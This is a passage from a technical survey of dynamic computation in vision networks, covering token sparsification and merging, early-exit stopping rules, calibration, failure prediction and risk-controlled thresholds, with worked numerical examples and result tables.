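E_i is an expert and g_i is the weight that the router gives it. At a width of 384, one expert uses about 1.18 million MACs per token. Eight experts have eight times as many parameters, but if k is 1, each token still uses about 1.18 million MACs, plus 384 × 8 = 3,072 for the router. Computation can still differ slightly between images, because developers often limit how many tokens an expert processes from a batch, and tokens over the limit skip the layer. The model's output for an image can then depend on the other images in its batch.

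### Looking again at a larger image

Halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter of the tokens. A coarse-to-fine model classifies a small copy first and processes a larger one only if the first answer is uncertain. Montello and colleagues describe a 2020 network that rearranged MSDNet in a similar way, running the coarsest features through its whole depth before computing any finer ones.

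*ProgResViT* (Hojjat, Haberer and Landsiedel, 2026) increases resolution and width together. The first round processes a 192-pixel copy of the image (144 tokens) with three of the model's six attention heads and half its width. The model stops if the entropy of the ten highest class probabilities is below a threshold. Otherwise, a second round processes a 240-pixel copy (225 tokens) at full width. A small module stretches and widens the first round's tokens to match the new ones, then adds them together. Both rounds use the same blocks, and learned multipliers adjust each channel to the round, block and resolution.

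On ImageNet, the first round alone reached 73.2 percent accuracy at 0.91 billion MACs. Running both rounds on every image gave 82.21 percent at 6.27 billion. When the threshold decided which images continued to the second round, accuracy was 82.18 percent at an average of 4.47 billion. The second round takes 5.36 billion MACs, so about two thirds of the images went through it. The user can adjust the average computation by changing the threshold, but the amount used for each image depends on the image itself. When only 40 percent of images continued, accuracy was 81.2 percent at an average of 3.05 billion.

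The higher resolution added little to this accuracy. A version that increased only the width between rounds reached 81.44 percent. Changing the resolution as well raised this to 81.74 percent, and adding the multipliers raised it to 82.20 percent. Hojjat and colleagues also point out that entropy cannot separate images that need more detail from images that the model will get wrong anyway, so the model runs both rounds on some images without benefit.

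### Gates that keep or drop tokens

Changing the resolution changes the number of tokens everywhere in the image, while a token gate can drop the background and keep the object. *Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, DynamicViT. It removes tokens at three points, for example before blocks 4, 7 and 10 of a 12-block transformer. At each point, a small network combines each token's features with an average over all remaining tokens, then outputs the probabilities of keeping and dropping that token. Dropped tokens never return, and the class token always stays.

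Training such a gate takes three additions to the usual procedure. The first is the Gumbel noise that Veit and Belongie used for gates on layers. With π for the gate's probabilities, g for the random numbers and τ for a temperature, the smooth version of the choice, known as the Gumbel-softmax, is

y_keep = exp((log π_keep + g_1) / τ) / [exp((log π_keep + g_1) / τ) + exp((log π_drop + g_2) / τ)]

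Suppose the gate gives a token a 0.7 probability of staying, and the random numbers are 0.2 for keeping and 1.5 for dropping. Adding each number to the log of its option's probability gives −0.16 for keeping and 0.30 for dropping, so the gate drops the token this time. At a temperature τ of 1, y_keep is 0.39. A small change in the gate's log-odds changes y_keep by y_keep × (1 − y_keep) / τ times as much, which is 0.24 here. A lower temperature brings y_keep closer to 0 or 1 (it is 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1) but makes the gradient less even.

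The second addition is masked attention. Images in a training batch drop different numbers of tokens, so removing the tokens would leave sequences of unequal length. Setting a dropped token to zero doesn't work either, because its score becomes 0 and the softmax turns that into exp(0) = 1. If two kept tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a zeroed third token still receives 9 percent of the attention. Rao and colleagues multiply each exponential by the gate's decision before normalising:

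A_ij = exp(P_ij) × G_ij / Σ_k exp(P_ik) × G_ik

P_ij is the score between tokens i and j. G_ij is 1 if token j stays and 0 if the gate has dropped it, except that G_ii is always 1 so that every token can attend to itself. The two kept tokens now get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, as if the third did not exist. This saves no computation during training, but after training the network can delete the dropped tokens.

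The third addition is a budget loss, λ(m − ρ)², where m is the mean keep rate, ρ is the target and λ is a weight. Veit and Belongie used the same kind of loss for layers. Without it, the gate ends up keeping every token. Suppose that dropping one token raises the classification loss by δ. If the gate keeps this token with probability p, the expected loss changes with p at a rate of −δ, so training raises p whenever δ is above zero, however small. Most tokens have a positive δ because they carry at least a little information and the transformer learned to classify with all tokens present.

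The budget loss adds a slope of 2λ(m − ρ)/N in the other direction. With 196 tokens, a weight of 2, a target of 0.7 and every token still present, this slope is 0.006. Dropping a token now lowers the total loss if δ is less than 0.006, so the least useful tokens go first. The slope shrinks to zero as the keep rate approaches 0.7. Below 0.7 it changes sign and favours keeping more tokens, which makes ρ a target and not a ceiling. (This treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't quite.)

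Veit and Belongie average over a batch before squaring the gap from the target rate. Applied to tokens, this would let one image keep 50 percent and another 90 percent without a penalty, as long as the batch average met the target. Rao and colleagues square the gap for each image separately, which penalises both images and pushes all images towards the same keep rate during training.

At inference, DynamicViT ranks an image's tokens by their predicted probability of staying and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked. The user sets the ratio of tokens to keep before training. With a ratio of 0.7, the three stages keep 137, 96 and 67 of the 196 tokens for every image, so the amount of computation is the same even though the choice of tokens depends on the image.

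AdaViT uses the same kind of noise and a similar squared loss, but its amount of computation does vary between images. Its loss averages the patch decisions over all blocks, so the network can keep more patches in early blocks and fewer in late ones. Meng and colleagues observed this pattern. On average, the network used 95 of 196 patches, 4.5 of 7 heads and 15.5 of 19 blocks. It used the least computation on pictures of parachutes and kites, and the most on pictures of shoe shops and barber shops.

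Meng and colleagues also tested random choices that used about the same amount of computation. These gave 33.0 percent accuracy, or 71.5 percent after fine-tuning the network to cope with them, compared with 81.1 percent for AdaViT's learned choices, so choosing the right parts clearly helps. The comparison doesn't test whether giving hard images more computation helps, because that would need a version that makes learned choices but uses the same amount of computation on every image.

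### Halting, sampling and merging

*A-ViT* (Yin, Vahdat and colleagues, 2021) applies Graves's halting method to individual tokens. (The paper was also first released under the name AdaViT, so the two methods are easy to confuse.) After each block, A-ViT takes the first of the token's numbers, t, and computes a halting score of σ(5t − 10), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For example, the score is 0.08 when t is 1.5 and 0.5 when t is 2. Once a token's scores add up to almost 1, the network drops it. Reusing an existing number adds almost no parameters, and setting a randomly chosen one to zero in the original models lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

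The training loss includes the ponder cost from the previous section, averaged over tokens. As Graves had found, results depended heavily on the weight given to this term. Yin and colleagues therefore add a second term that pulls the average halting scores towards a bell curve centred on a chosen block. In one comparison with a target of nine blocks, this addition raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Each token's actual depth still depends on the image, although the user chooses the average depth in training.

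For a static comparison, Yin and colleagues trained an eight-block version of the same small transformer. A-ViT was 1.4 points more accurate at a similar speed. Accuracy changed much more than average on some classes, rising from 56 to 74 percent on thrones and falling from 80 to 62 percent on sewing machines. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so each of these changes amounts to nine images, and the largest changes among a thousand classes will be partly due to chance.

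A-ViT needed 100 epochs of fine-tuning. *Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers* (Fayyaz, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, ATS, that can be used on a trained transformer without fine-tuning. ATS scores each token by multiplying the class token's attention to it by the length of its value vector, then scales the scores to sum to 1. It lays the scores end to end along a line from 0 to 1, marks K evenly spaced points on the line, and keeps each token whose segment contains a point.

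With four tokens and K = 4, the points are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the scores are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first three points fall on the first token and the last on the third, so only two tokens remain. If all the scores are 0.25, all four remain. A plain background therefore leads to fewer tokens than a cluttered scene. The user sets the cap K and can change it without retraining. Keeping the K highest-scoring tokens works less well, partly because similar tokens share the class token's attention, so each may score too low to be kept even though one of them would be useful later.

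*Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) also avoids fine-tuning. It places a token filter before the transformer, so the transformer blocks don't change.

ToMe merges tokens rather than dropping them. *Token Merging* (2022) describes a procedure that runs in every block, between the attention layer and the two-layer network:

1. Split the tokens alternately into two sets, A and B.
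2. Link each token in A to the most similar token in B, by comparing their keys.
3. Keep the r most similar links and average the tokens that they join, weighted by how many patches each token already represents.
4. Put the two sets back together.

Without a correction, a merged token that stands for several patches gets only one token's share of attention. *ToSA* (2025), a later merging method, gives the correction as adding log s to the score of a token that represents s patches. This multiplies the token's exponential in the softmax by s, as if all s patches were still there. Removing r = 8 tokens per block takes a 12-block transformer from 196 patch tokens to 100, whatever the image. The user sets r and can change it at any time.

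Later versions of token merging mostly change which tokens merge. *Learning to Merge Tokens via Decoupled Embedding for Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) trains a separate representation for comparing tokens. *Lossless Token Merging Even Without Fine-Tuning in Vision Transformers* (2025) sorts tokens by size in the last layers so that two large merged tokens never combine.

The table lists what each method saved. Operations are in billions per image.

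| Method and base model | Tokens removed | Accuracy before and after | Operations before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicViT, DeiT-S | Fixed number | 79.8% → 79.3% | 4.6 → 2.9 |
| AdaViT, T2T-ViT-19 | Varies by image | 81.9% → 81.1% | 8.5 → 3.9 |
| A-ViT, DeiT-S | Varies by image | 78.9% → 78.6% | 4.6 → 3.6 |
| ATS, several models | Varies, up to a cap | About unchanged | About half |
| ToMe, ViT-S on aircraft photographs | Fixed number | 78.6% → 78.3% | 31.6 → 18.1 |

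The first four rows are for ImageNet, and the last is from a single training run by Kriuk and Sobhy. The DeiT-S counts were published as FLOPs, but the formula above gives 4.5 billion MACs for that model's blocks, so they are actually MACs. The rows don't give a reliable ranking of the methods, because papers report different results for the same method. Yin and colleagues put DynamicViT at 78.3 percent for 3.4 billion operations, just below A-ViT, but Rao and colleagues report 79.6 percent for the same number of operations. Part of the gap arises because DeiT-S itself is 0.9 points less accurate in Yin and colleagues' setup.

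According to *Token Merging*, letting the number of tokens vary between images improves accuracy but is usually impractical, because images in a batch then need padding. ATS and A-ViT use less computation on easy images, but they have this padding problem, and an attacker can try to increase the computation they use.

### One model for many budgets

DynamicViT needs retraining whenever its budget changes. *AdaPerceiver* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to run at many settings of width, depth and token count. The model copies information from the image's tokens into 32 to 256 separate latent tokens, processes those in up to 21 blocks, and produces its answer from them. Users can choose the number of latent tokens, one of three widths, and the block at which to stop.

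Training every combination separately would take too much computation. Jajal and colleagues instead restrict attention so that each group of latent tokens can use earlier groups but not later ones. The first 32 tokens then hold the same values whether or not the other 224 are present. A single pass through the blocks therefore provides training examples for every token count and depth, while the width varies at random from image to image. A much larger transformer is the teacher throughout training.

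By default, the user sets the amount of computation, which is the same for every image. Jajal and colleagues also tested two ways to adjust it to each image, an exit threshold and a small policy network that sets the token count.

| Setting | Who sets the cost | ImageNet accuracy | Billion FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | User | 85.4% | 100.8 |
| 128 tokens | User | 85.0% | 52.5 |
| 96 tokens | User | 84.5% | 40.4 |
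| 256 tokens, exit at 0.95 confidence | Input | 85.4% | 76.5 |
| 128 tokens, exit at 0.90 confidence | Input | 84.7% | 35.0 |
| Policy picks tokens, exit at 0.90 | Input | 85.0% | 46.9 |

The exit threshold saves 24 percent at 256 tokens with no loss of accuracy. But a user who accepts 85.0 percent accuracy can save 48 percent by using 128 tokens for every image, and the learned policy improves on that by only another 11 percent. Cutting tokens reduced accuracy less than cutting width did.

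These counts seem to be true FLOPs, since the formula gives about 47 billion MACs for the blocks at 256 tokens. ProgResViT's MACs therefore have to be doubled for a fair comparison. A version of ProgResViT that also learned from a larger teacher reached 84.9 percent at an average of 11.1 billion MACs, or about 22 billion FLOPs. The two models had different teachers and training data, but AdaPerceiver, despite its flexibility, doesn't appear to need the least compute for a given accuracy.

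Jajal and colleagues also report an ideal policy that picks, for each image, the setting that gives the right answer with the least compute. It would reach 93.6 percent accuracy at 32.5 billion FLOPs. A real policy is unlikely to come close, because the ideal one uses the correct answers to choose settings and benefits whenever any of the many settings is right by luck.

### More detail in selected regions

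Kriuk and Sobhy's foveated transformer adds tokens where they seem useful. (It is unrelated to the Foveated Dynamic Transformer, discussed later with the tests on corrupted images.) The model first classifies a 224-pixel copy of the image, divided into 256 cells. It then picks the K cells that receive the most attention from the class token in the last block and replaces each with four patches from the 448-pixel original. With K = 64, this gives 192 coarse and 256 fine patches, which the model runs through the same transformer from the beginning. The two passes together need 17.7 billion MACs, compared with 31.6 billion for one pass over the whole image at 448 pixels.

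They tested it on five sets of photographs in which the classes look alike, such as species of birds and models of aircraft. Its training includes a loss on the first, coarse answer, so they also trained a static 448-pixel model with this extra loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs.

| Dataset | Static | Static with extra loss | Foveated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
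| NABirds | 90.6 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| Cars | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Dogs | 87.4 | 87.3 | 87.2 |

Most of foveation's apparent accuracy gain over the ordinary static model on three datasets comes from the extra loss, as the middle column shows. Foveation alone reduces operations by 44 percent, but time per image fell by only 26 percent. It lowers accuracy by about half a point on aircraft and makes no clear difference on the other datasets. The attention does find useful regions, since choosing cells at random lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points.

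The user sets K, and every image then takes the same amount of computation without the optional confidence test. The test skips the second pass when the first answer is confident enough. The model can reach 14.9 billion MACs either by refining 32 cells in every image or by using the test to refine 64 cells in the least confident 76 percent of images and none in the rest. Using the test was more accurate on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.6 points, partly because the model had trained with 64 cells. Compared with models trained with 32 cells, its advantage was about 1 point on aircraft, 0.4 on cars and under 0.2 on the other three datasets.

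The confidence test also has to select the intended share of new images for refinement. Kriuk and Sobhy aimed for 81 percent. When they set the threshold on training images, the model refined 90 to 93 percent of the test images, because its confidence was higher on images it had been trained on. Setting the threshold on held-out images brought the share to 80 to 84 percent.

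## Setting the rule that decides when to stop

An exit rule turns the scores at an exit into a decision to stop or continue, usually by comparing one number with a threshold. The builder chooses which number to use and where to set the threshold.

### Confidence, agreement and learned rules

The stopping rule usually uses the softmax confidence, the margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities) or the entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k. If the rule uses entropy, the network stops when the entropy is low enough.

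These measures can rank the same images differently. Suppose an exit gives one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another 0.50 for one class and 0.05 for each of ten others. The softmax confidence is 0.50 for both. The margins are 0.05 and 0.45, so a margin rule would stop sooner on the second image. The entropies are 0.86 and 1.84, so an entropy rule would stop sooner on the first.

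A patience rule stops once several exits in a row give the same answer, regardless of their confidence. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, credit it to PABEE, a method for language models. If three exits must agree, no image can leave before the third, so easy images take more computation than they would under a confidence rule. Agreement is also limited evidence that the answer is right, because the exits share their early layers and can make the same mistake. *SQUAD* (2026) instead looks for a quorum among several early-exit networks, whose mistakes should be less alike, but this requires running more than one network.

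With a learned rule, a small trained module decides when to stop. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a network that examines an image in up to four steps. After each step, a "stop head" outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the network stops if the score is at least a threshold τ. Training the stop head took 15 to 20 extra epochs, and the builder still has to choose τ. *ExitLUT* (2026), a design for reprogrammable chips, builds the stopping conditions for each class into the chip's lookup tables, so the chip never computes a confidence score.

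### Choosing thresholds to fit a budget

When all exits share one threshold, the builder can try several values and compare the results. *Adaptive AI* (2026) reports such a comparison for a four-exit MobileNetV2 tested on 100 ImageNet classes. A threshold of 0.7 cut average computation by 41 percent, to about 185 million MACs, and lowered accuracy by about 1 percent.

Separate thresholds allow for differences between exits but are hard to search. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, count 100 million combinations for ten candidate values at each of eight exits. Huang and colleagues avoid the search by deciding in advance what share of images should stop at each exit:

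share_j = q^j / Σ_l q^l, for exits numbered from 0

With four exits at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the computation, setting q = 0.5 means that 53, 27, 13 and 7 percent of images leave at each exit in turn, and the average image uses 43 percent of the full computation. With q = 2, the shares reverse and the average rises to 82 percent. The builder picks q to fit the budget, then uses validation images to set each exit's threshold so that it produces the chosen share. For q = 0.5, the first threshold is the confidence that 53 percent of validation images exceed.

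This method depends only on how each exit ranks the images. Halving every confidence at an exit would halve the threshold too, so the same images would stop there. The method meets a computation budget on data like the validation set, but it doesn't limit the number of errors.

### More depth does not help every image

Average accuracy usually rises with depth, but a later exit can give a worse answer for a particular image. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, examined an MSDNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its test accuracy increased at every exit, but for one test image the probability of the correct class was about 0.75 at the second exit, near zero at the fourth, about 0.8 at the fifth and sixth, and near zero again at the last.

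For about 25 percent of the test images, the probability of the correct class fell by at least 0.5 between one exit and a later one. The network classified about 30 percent of the images correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. The last exit classified some of these correctly, so the share that the full model got wrong after an earlier exit got them right is smaller.

Underthinking means stopping with a wrong answer before the first exit that would have been right, and overthinking means continuing past an exit that was right and ending with a wrong answer. Raising the threshold reduces underthinking but can increase overthinking. Mofakhami and colleagues tested a small MSDNet on CIFAR-100. It reached 71.8 percent accuracy with about half of its layers, compared with 71.6 percent when every answer matched the last layer's. The difference is within the variation between training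 runs, but the result shows that stopping early need not reduce accuracy.

One simple remedy is to return the most confident answer so far instead of the latest one. Jazbec and colleagues found this a strong baseline that earlier work had overlooked. Their own method multiplies the exits' predictions together. In its strict form, it keeps a class only if that class has scored above a cutoff at every exit so far. If five classes remain after one exit and two after the next, the probability of each remaining class rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The correct class never loses probability unless it is removed.

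The strict form is inaccurate because it has to pick at random among the surviving classes. A softer version, which gives higher scores more weight, kept average accuracy about the same and greatly reduced the reversals without retraining. It suits a device that may have to interrupt the network at any moment. It deliberately makes the early exits less confident, so a builder who also uses a confidence threshold would have to set that threshold again.

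### The case for calibrating exits

An overconfident exit causes underthinking because its wrong answers clear the confidence threshold. Mofakhami and colleagues gave a plain photograph of a snake to a vision transformer with a classifier at every layer. With a threshold of 0.75, the network stopped at layer 5 and answered incorrectly.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides an exit's raw scores by a number T before the softmax. The builder chooses T on held-out images so that confidence matches accuracy more closely. With T = 2, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.63 instead of 0.84.

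Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, also account for uncertainty about the network's weights. They replace the weights in each exit's last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values, a technique called the Laplace approximation. The distribution is wide where the training data do little to determine the weights. Each exit draws 50 sets of raw scores, applies the softmax to each set and averages the results.

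Averaging lowers the confidence when the draws disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and the trained weights give one a score 3 higher than the other, for a confidence of 0.95. If three draws put its lead at 1, 3 and 5, the average confidence is 0.89. If they put it at −1, 3 and 7, the average is 0.74. Most of the computation can happen before the network is in use. For 1,000 classes and 50 draws, this cuts the operations that depend on the number of classes from 435 million to 100,000 per exit.

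Meronen and colleagues also average each exit's prediction with those of earlier exits, weighting each by the computation needed to reach it. If three exits with weights of 1, 2 and 3 put the probability of a class at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.95, the average is 0.61, so a sudden jump in confidence doesn't immediately stop the network. In one comparison, the two changes raised accuracy at an MSDNet's second-to-last exit from 69.1 to 70.9 percent.

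Mofakhami and colleagues later tested the Laplace approximation and found that it stopped earliest and missed most of their accuracy targets. However, they drew one set of scores instead of 50 and used default settings instead of tuning each exit as Meronen and colleagues had, so their test isn't a fair one of the full method.

### Using measured accuracy instead of confidence

Mofakhami and colleagues' own method, performance control, leaves the confidence unchanged and uses it to look up accuracy on held-out images. For each exit, they sort these images into 50 bins by confidence and record the accuracy in each bin. The network stops if the accuracy in the matching bin reaches the user's target. For example, an exit might give a new image a confidence of 0.92 when its predictions were correct for only 78 percent of held-out images with similar confidence. The network would stop for a target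 of 73 percent but continue for a target of 80 percent. Because some bins hold few images, a second version smooths the accuracies by averaging over the 150 held-out images with the closest confidence.

On CIFAR-100 with a target accuracy of 73 percent, an eight-layer MSDNet with the smoothed version reached 73.97 percent and used 3.02 layers on average. An ordinary confidence threshold of 0.73 gave 72.72 percent, just below the target, with 2.43 layers. When Mofakhami and colleagues set a lower target, the smoothed version reached 72.97 percent with 2.62 layers. These results lie close to a single curve of accuracy against computation, so the method's main benefit seems to be control over accuracy, not higher accuracy for the same computation.

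They also compared this large MSDNet with a smaller one run in full. With early exits, the large network was more accurate at the same or lower average cost:

| Dataset | Small network, run in full | Large network with exits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | 70.7% | 72.1% |

This is good evidence for early exits, since a builder would otherwise use a smaller static network. But performance control did not consistently help underconfident networks. The tables for performance control should also come from the images that reach each exit, as CalexNet's thresholds do.

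### What calibration leaves out

*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that better calibrated exits don't necessarily make a better early-exit network, contrary to what all the work above assumes.

In the strongest form of calibration, an exit's probabilities equal the true probabilities for every image. If 60 percent of people would label a blurry photograph "wolf" and 40 percent "husky", a perfectly calibrated exit outputs 0.6 and 0.4. All perfectly calibrated exits would therefore give the same outputs for every image, and the builder could delete everything after the first exit. Real networks never reach this level of calibration, but it follows that an early-exit network is useful only because its exits are imperfect in different ways.

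Ordinary calibration is a much weaker requirement, because it only compares confidence with accuracy across groups of images. Suppose an exit assigns 70 percent confidence to every image and classifies 70 percent of them correctly. Its calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because every image leaves at a threshold of 0.6 and none do at 0.8.

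An exit rule needs a good ranking of images, and temperature scaling changes the ranking only slightly. Kubaty and colleagues give a four-class example in which it reverses the order of two images. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others. A has the higher confidence at first, but at a temperature of 0.3 the confidences become 0.59 for A and 0.77 for B. At a low temperature, the ranking depends mostly on how far the top class leads the second.

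This matters because they follow Huang and colleagues in setting thresholds so that a chosen share of images stops at each exit, so temperature can affect their results only by changing how images rank by confidence. They calibrated an MSDNet on CIFAR-100, then multiplied the temperatures of its early exits by 0.3, which made those exits badly overconfident. The overconfident version had a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the calibrated one. With a single fixed threshold for all exits, overconfidence would still cause mistakes by making the network stop too early on some images.

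Calibrated confidence also doesn't measure whether a later exit would do better. Two images might both have a confidence of 0.4 at the second exit, so a rule based only on confidence would make the same decision for both. But if the third exit would get one of them right and no exit would ever get the other right, only the first image justifies more computation.

Extra depth helps only if later exits divide the images more finely than earlier ones. Suppose an exit assigns "cat" a probability of 0.5 for 100 images, 50 of which show cats. The next exit splits them into 50 images with a probability of 0.9 and 50 with 0.1, matching the true shares. Both exits are calibrated, but the later one classifies 90 of the images correctly instead of 50. Kubaty and colleagues prove that the average loss can't increase if every later grouping subdivides the earlier ones. They don't offer a method for training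 a network to do this, and they note that measuring the groupings in a real network would be nearly impossible.

### Predicting whether more computation will help

Their practical alternative is early-exit failure prediction. They define the right decision at an exit as continuing if its answer is wrong and a later exit's answer would be correct, and stopping otherwise.

The right decision isn't available in use, so a small two-layer module at each exit learns to predict it. Its inputs are the five highest class probabilities at that exit and the corresponding probabilities from earlier exits. Kubaty and colleagues freeze the trained network, run held-out images through every exit to find the right decisions, and train the modules on those decisions. The stopping rule then applies a threshold to the module's output. The modules add about 0.001 percent to the network's operations.

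The table gives accuracy in percent at three average budgets, as shares of the full computation.

| Network and data | Score used for stopping | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 71.4 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| | Calibrated confidence | 71.9 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| | Failure prediction | 73.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | Confidence | 39.7 | 71.0 | 80.2 |
| | Calibrated confidence | 39.4 | 72.0 | 80.3 |
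| | Failure prediction | 40.2 | 72.5 | 80.4 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | Confidence | 34.0 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| | Calibrated confidence | 33.7 | 63.0 | 77.5 |
| | Failure prediction | 34.5 | 63.5 | 77.6 |

Failure prediction beats calibrated confidence in every case, by 0.8 to 1.4 points at the smallest budget but only about 0.1 at the largest. Calibration usually helps a little too, but the experiments show that a low calibration error is a poor predictor of how well the network will perform.

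Kubaty and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the extra module itself or from what it learns to predict by training the same module to predict only whether the current answer is correct. On a ResNet-34 with Tiny ImageNet, accuracy at a quarter of the computation was 48.9 percent with temperature scaling, 49.1 percent with this correctness module and 50.7 percent with failure prediction. At half the computation, accuracy was 63.0, 63.5 and 64.1 percent. Considering later exits, as failure prediction does, therefore accounts for most of the gain over temperature scaling at the smaller budget and about half of it at the larger one.

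Kubaty and colleagues call an image "futile" if no exit gets it right. A calibrated network has low confidence on these images at every exit, so it uses the most computation on images it will get wrong anyway. A network that uses failure prediction is meant to stop on them immediately. This saves computation, but the network then gives a wrong answer with a high score. A system that refers doubtful images to a person therefore can't use this score to find them and needs a separate measure of confidence.

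Two thresholds would distinguish the cases. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses them for language models that reason step by step. The model stops above the upper threshold because it is confident, or below the lower one because further reasoning seems unlikely to help. A vision system could return the answer in the first case and refer the image to a person in the second.

### Limiting the risk of stopping early

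Unlike these rules, risk control guarantees a limit on errors, under stated assumptions, by choosing the threshold from held-out calibration images. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) applies it to trained early-exit networks without changing their weights. The paper uses two main measures of the harm from stopping early.

The performance-gap risk is the average loss with early exits minus the average loss of the full model. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the accuracy lost by stopping early. The consistency risk is the share of images on which the early answer differs from the full model's answer. Measuring it doesn't require labels, so it is easy to do on images from the place where the network will be used.

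Suppose that on 1,000 images, stopping early turns 60 right answers into wrong ones and 25 wrong answers into right ones, and changes 15 wrong answers into different wrong ones. The performance gap is (60 − 25) / 1,000 = 3.5 percent. The consistency risk is (60 + 25 + 15) / 1,000 = 10 percent. The consistency risk is never smaller than the performance gap, so a limit on the consistency risk also limits the accuracy lost.

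To choose the threshold, the builder measures the risk R on n calibration images at each candidate value and takes the lowest threshold for which

nR / (n + 1) + B / (n + 1) ≤ e

B is the largest possible loss on one image and e is the tolerance. For the consistency risk, B is 1 and nR is the number of disagreements. With e = 0.05 and 1,000 images, the number of disagreements plus 1 must be at most 0.05 × 1,001 = 50.05, so the rule allows 49 disagreements. With 100 images, the limit is 5.05 and the rule allows 4. With fewer than 19 images, the limit is below 1, so even zero disagreements would not be enough and the network would have to run in full every time.

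The formula amounts to adding one imaginary image with the worst possible loss, since the next real image's loss isn't known in advance. The next image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 images in the combined set, so if the average loss over that set is at most e, the expected loss on the next image is too.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, so a particular set can be misleading. For example, a threshold with a true disagreement rate of 8 percent will produce 4 or fewer disagreements in 100 images about 9 percent of the time. For a stronger guarantee, Jazbec and colleagues compute an upper bound on the true risk and require this bound to be below e. The risk then stays within the tolerance for at least 90 percent of calibration sets.

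They tested both versions on ImageNet with four early-exit networks, including MSDNet. The reductions in mean exit depth, averaged over the networks, were as follows.

| Calibration images | Guarantee holds | Gap, e = 1% | Gap, e = 5% | Consistency, e = 1% | Consistency, e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | On average | 47% | 61% | 34% | 51% |
| 100 | With 90% probability | 0% | 46% | 0% | 38% |
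| 1,000 | On average | 50% | 64% | 39% | 52% |
| 1,000 | With 90% probability | 38% | 60% | 31% | 50% |

The measured risk, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the tolerance in every case. A tolerance of 5 percent allows a loss of five points of accuracy, which is a lot on ImageNet, so the 1 percent columns are probably more relevant to most builders. At that level, the stronger guarantee permits no early exits with 100 calibration images but saves 31 to 38 percent of the depth with 1,000. Collecting more calibration images takes little effort and lets builders have the stronger guarantee while keeping most of the savings.

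Part of the saving comes from overthinking, where an early answer is right but the full model's is wrong. The loss for such an image is −1, which offsets an error elsewhere. An earlier risk-control method for language models counted these cases as zero and therefore stopped later than necessary.

Risk control can also protect the quality of the predicted probabilities. Jazbec and colleagues measure this with the Brier loss, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest). Its largest value is 2, so B is 2. With 1,000 calibration images, a 5 percent tolerance and the average guarantee, depth fell by 56 percent, compared with 64 percent when controlling accuracy alone.

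The choice of confidence measure made little difference in their tests on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Under the stronger guarantee, with a 5 percent tolerance for lost accuracy, using softmax confidence reduced depth by 34 percent, and using margin or entropy reduced it by 36 percent.

### What the guarantee depends on

Risk control assumes that the calibration images and the images processed in deployment are drawn independently from the same distribution. A new camera or season can break this assumption, so Bajpai and Hanawal adjust the threshold while the network runs.

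The method also assumes that the network improves with depth on average, and the proof concludes from this that raising the threshold never increases the risk. That doesn't quite follow, because raising a threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 affects only the images with confidence between those values, and later exits could do worse on those images even if they do better overall. A builder can check for this by plotting the measured risk at every candidate threshold to see whether it ever rises as the threshold increases.

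Even when the assumptions hold, an early answer that matches the full model's can still be wrong. If the full model is wrong on 25 percent of images and early answers differ from its answers on 5 percent, the early-exit network could be wrong on as many as 30 percent. The limit on disagreement also applies to all images together, not to each class. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a 5 percent disagreement rate allows 2,500 disagreements, which could in principle include every image in 50 of the 1,000 classes. Measuring the risk separately for each class of interest would show whether disagreements are concentrated there.

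### A separate limit for each exit

Jazbec and colleagues use one threshold for all exits and describe this as a key limitation. *SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each exit. It also limits a different kind of error, the share of wrong answers among the images that leave at a given exit, whether or not the full model would have got them right. To make the early exits more accurate, *SAFE-KD* trains them by distillation from a slowly updated copy of the network. It also trains them to agree with the last exit.

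Khazem reports these results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a target of 5 percent. Depth is the average share of the network that an image passes through.

| Stopping rule | Error among early exits | Overall accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.9 | 6.8% | 81.5% | 0.72 |
| Entropy below 0.5 | 7.5% | 80.9% | 0.65 |
| SAFE-KD | 4.8% | 82.3% | 0.59 |

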